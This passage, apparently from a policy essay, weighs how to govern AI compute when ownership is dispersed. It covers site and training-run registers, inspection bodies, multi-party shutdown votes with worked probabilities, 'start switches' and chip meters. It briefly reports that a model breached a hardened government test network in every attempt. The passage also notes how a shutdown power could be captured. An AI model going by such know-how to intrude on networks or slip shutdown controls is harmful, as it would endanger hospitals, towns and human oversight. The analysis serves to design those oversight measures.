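Defences are worth building whatever happens to hardware ownership, because people already have copies of capable open-weight models. But the AISI test suggests good defences are hard to build. GPT-6.2 Astra got into the test network every time, even though security specialists had helped design it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed it. Active defenders with equally good AI might have stopped it. Many towns and hospitals lack such defenders and have less secure networks than AISI's, and a lag of four to seven months gives them little time to prepare. Biological defences may take longer because they involve equipment in buildings and laboratories.

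Sastry and colleagues offer a way to combine the two approaches. Governments could give defenders subsidised time on large, supervised machines to find and repair weaknesses before attackers with less powerful hardware exploit them. This would help protect small owners but leave them dependent on the large sites for their safety.

### Compromises and their cost to owners

Overseers and owners could share control in several ways. Each costs the owners some independence.

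| Arrangement | What overseers gain | What owners give up |
|---|---|---|
| Registering sites above a set size | A record of who has how many chips | Privacy, since a hostile government could use the list to find them |
| Registering joint training runs | An organiser who is responsible for each run | The freedom to start a joint run without telling anyone |
| Inspection by several bodies | Findings that don't depend on one government's honesty | Staff time and some confidentiality |
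| Shutdown orders that several bodies must approve | A lawful way to stop a dangerous run | The right to decide alone when their machines stop |
| Chips that need regular permission to run | A way to stop owners who disobey | Nearly all their independence from whoever grants permission |

Registering joint training runs is probably the most useful measure for the effort involved. If a hundred towns train a model together, their organiser can file one registration listing the participants, the planned compute and the safety tests. This removes most of the paperwork that dispersed ownership creates, but it doesn't detect groups that deliberately avoid registering.

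A register of sites would make seizure easier, but by less than it might seem, because suppliers already keep delivery records that a government could demand. The law could exempt small servers, give the register to an independent body to keep, and require a court order before police or intelligence agencies could consult it.

Inspectors are more likely to keep owners' trust if the owners help choose them. Garrido-Merchán explains Elinor Ostrom's finding that monitors in lasting shared systems were users themselves or accountable to the users. Those systems also had quick, cheap ways to settle disputes. A network of owners could elect one inspection body, while the national regulator and a foreign partner each ran another. All three would need strict limits on what they could copy, since the machines might hold a hospital's records or a company's research.

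A shutdown needs more agreement than an inspection, but requiring too much would make the power to shut down training useless. Suppose five bodies vote independently, each with a 10% chance of supporting a wrongful shutdown and a 90% chance of supporting a justified one.

| Approval needed | Chance that a wrongful shutdown goes ahead | Chance that a justified shutdown goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One body acting alone | 10% | 90% |
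| Any three of the five | 0.9% | 99% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring three of the five bodies to agree is better on both counts than trusting one, but only if the bodies are independent. A president who could appoint or dismiss the heads of three of them would effectively control the off switch.

Sastry and colleagues discuss a shared "start switch", which lets chips begin a job only after every party approves it. They compare it to nuclear weapon locks that take more than one person to open, but note that it gives each party a veto. If five parties each had a 10% chance of refusing a harmless job, it would go ahead only 59% of the time. Owners keep far more independence under a shared stop switch, because their machines continue to run unless enough parties agree to stop them. A start switch might be justified for the largest training runs, but it would be a poor way to control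 a town's everyday services.

Technical controls of this kind are also years away. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips to record how much computing they do would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. A scheme that starts now would have to rely on records, visits and legal orders. An owner can still disobey an order and defend that choice in court, which makes it easier to resist an unlawful shutdown but also means that someone may have to go to the building to enforce a lawful one.
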